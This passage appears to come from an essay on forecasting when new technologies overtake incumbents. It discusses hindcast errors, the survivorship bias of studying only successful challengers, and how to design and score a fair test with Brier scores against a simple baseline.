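The crossing moves from 2002 to 2008 if the item is a high-definition film instead of a short clip. A shift of six years for a ratio of 20 implies that the gap was closing by about 0.5 a year in natural-log units. A forecaster in 1990 who knew both trends perfectly could still have been six years out by choosing the wrong item.

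The fitted lines added a further error. A line fitted to all the internet prices, from 1983 to 2010, put the album crossing in 1996, while a line fitted only to prices from 1995 onward put it in 2001. Both fits included data from long after the crossing, so a true hindcast would probably have been less accurate. The two lines agreed more closely for video clips, giving 2001 and 2002. Benson and Magee conclude that the method reduces uncertainty about timing without removing it, which seems fair for these two cases, although they chose the internet after it had already succeeded.

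Kholod (2011), in *Reading Market Signal for Disruptive Innovation*, looked for an earlier warning in three pairs of products, including film and digital cameras. Kholod's proposed signal was the moment when the two sales curves run at right angles to each other. That moment depends on the units, so counting cameras in thousands instead of millions would move it. Kholod also filled in part of the film-camera series by assuming that it was symmetrical, so the result is of little use to a forecaster.

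### The missing false alarms

People mostly remember technology races in which the new method overtook the old one. In the table of past forecasts, the alternatives to the hard disk were the only challengers that had failed to catch up. A study that starts from known crossings can show how many of them the trend lines predicted, but not how often the trend lines predicted a crossing that never happened.

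Trend-line forecasts can seem much more accurate when they are judged only on the challengers that succeeded. Suppose a forecaster follows 200 challengers, of which 20 will overtake their incumbents within ten years. By extending the trend lines, the forecaster predicts a crossing for 16 of those 20 and for 45 of the 180 that will fail. A historian who studies only the 20 successes finds that the method worked 80 percent of the time. But of the forecaster's 61 predicted crossings, only 16, or 26 percent, will happen.

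Including only crossings that have already happened also distorts the errors in the dates. If someone predicted in 2018 that a challenger would win by 2022, and it is still behind, that forecast is already more than four years early and its error is growing. The forecast will not appear in a collection of crossings until the crossing happens, if it ever does, so such collections leave out many of the worst early forecasts. The even split between early and late in the table may be due to which cases were available.

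Databases of technologies reduce selection bias but don't remove it. Farmer and Lafond's hindcasts included many technologies that never overtook another, but excluded those whose costs had not clearly fallen. Sood and colleagues included weak competitors as well as winners in each market, but chose the markets partly because long records existed.

### Designing a fair hindcast

In a fair test, researchers must set the rules before anyone looks at the outcomes. They would first pick the fields, preferably at random from a broad list, and then choose metrics that buyers or specialists were using at the time. They would also define a crossing, for example by requiring the challenger to lead in two consecutive results, to avoid counting a brief first lead like that of LCD monitors.

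The next choice is a rule for selecting challengers. For example, every January the test could include each method that does the incumbent's job, has at least one published result and reaches at least a fifth of the incumbent's performance. A stricter rule requiring three results would make the trend lines look better, but it would leave out neural translation in 2015. If the forecasting method cannot produce a forecast for a challenger, the test should assign that challenger a default probability and score that.

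Each forecast may use only results published by its date, even if the experiments were run earlier. Metaculus's spring 2026 result was published in September, so earlier forecasts can't use it. The researcher also has to include challengers that stalled, were abandoned or were overtaken by another newcomer.

To score the whole distribution and not only the central date, a researcher can ask the forecaster for the probability that the crossing will have happened within one year, two years, and so on up to ten. The researcher then computes the Brier score for each probability and averages the scores. The probabilities do not have to reach 100 percent, because the crossing may never happen. If the challenger is still behind, the researcher scores only the years that have already passed.

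The forecasts' scores mean little unless they are compared with those of a simple baseline, such as always predicting "no crossing within three years". Suppose that 100 new methods are tested and 10 of them overtake the older method within three years. The trend lines predict that 20 will do so, including 8 of the 10 that do.

| Three-year forecast | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Certain crossing for the 20, none for the other 80 | 0.14 |
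| No crossing for any of the 100 | 0.10 |
| 10 percent for every challenger | 0.09 |
| 70 percent for the 20, 5 percent for the others | 0.086 |
| 40 percent for the 20, 5 percent for the others | 0.068 |

In this example, a forecaster who predicts 20 crossings does worse than one who always predicts none, even though the 20 include 8 of the 10 crossings that happen. A forecaster who uses the same trend lines but assigns more modest probabilities does clearly better than both. The trend lines contain useful information, but a forecaster who reads only a single date from them loses it.

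The three-year rule is a strong alternative where progress is slow. For the lamp that needs two random jumps, it is right 83 percent of the time. In the table of past forecasts, it would have worked for solar panels, hard disks and Christensen's electric cars, but failed for translation, chess, weather and AI forecasting. The table includes those cases because crossings happened, which biases it against the rule, but three years is also a very long time in AI. A fair test would set the period for each field before scoring anything, perhaps using the usual gap between major advances.

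Such a test would also need many fields. If the trend lines predict 8 of 10 crossings, the 95 percent confidence interval for their true success rate runs from 44 to 97 percent. Making a new forecast every year for the same pair of technologies adds little evidence, because the forecasts overlap and share one outcome.

None of the studies above meets all these conditions. The data that Sood and colleagues collected could support a first attempt, since their 25 technologies form 42 pairs of rivals within the six markets. But many of those pairs share a technology, so they would provide much less evidence than 42 independent pairs.
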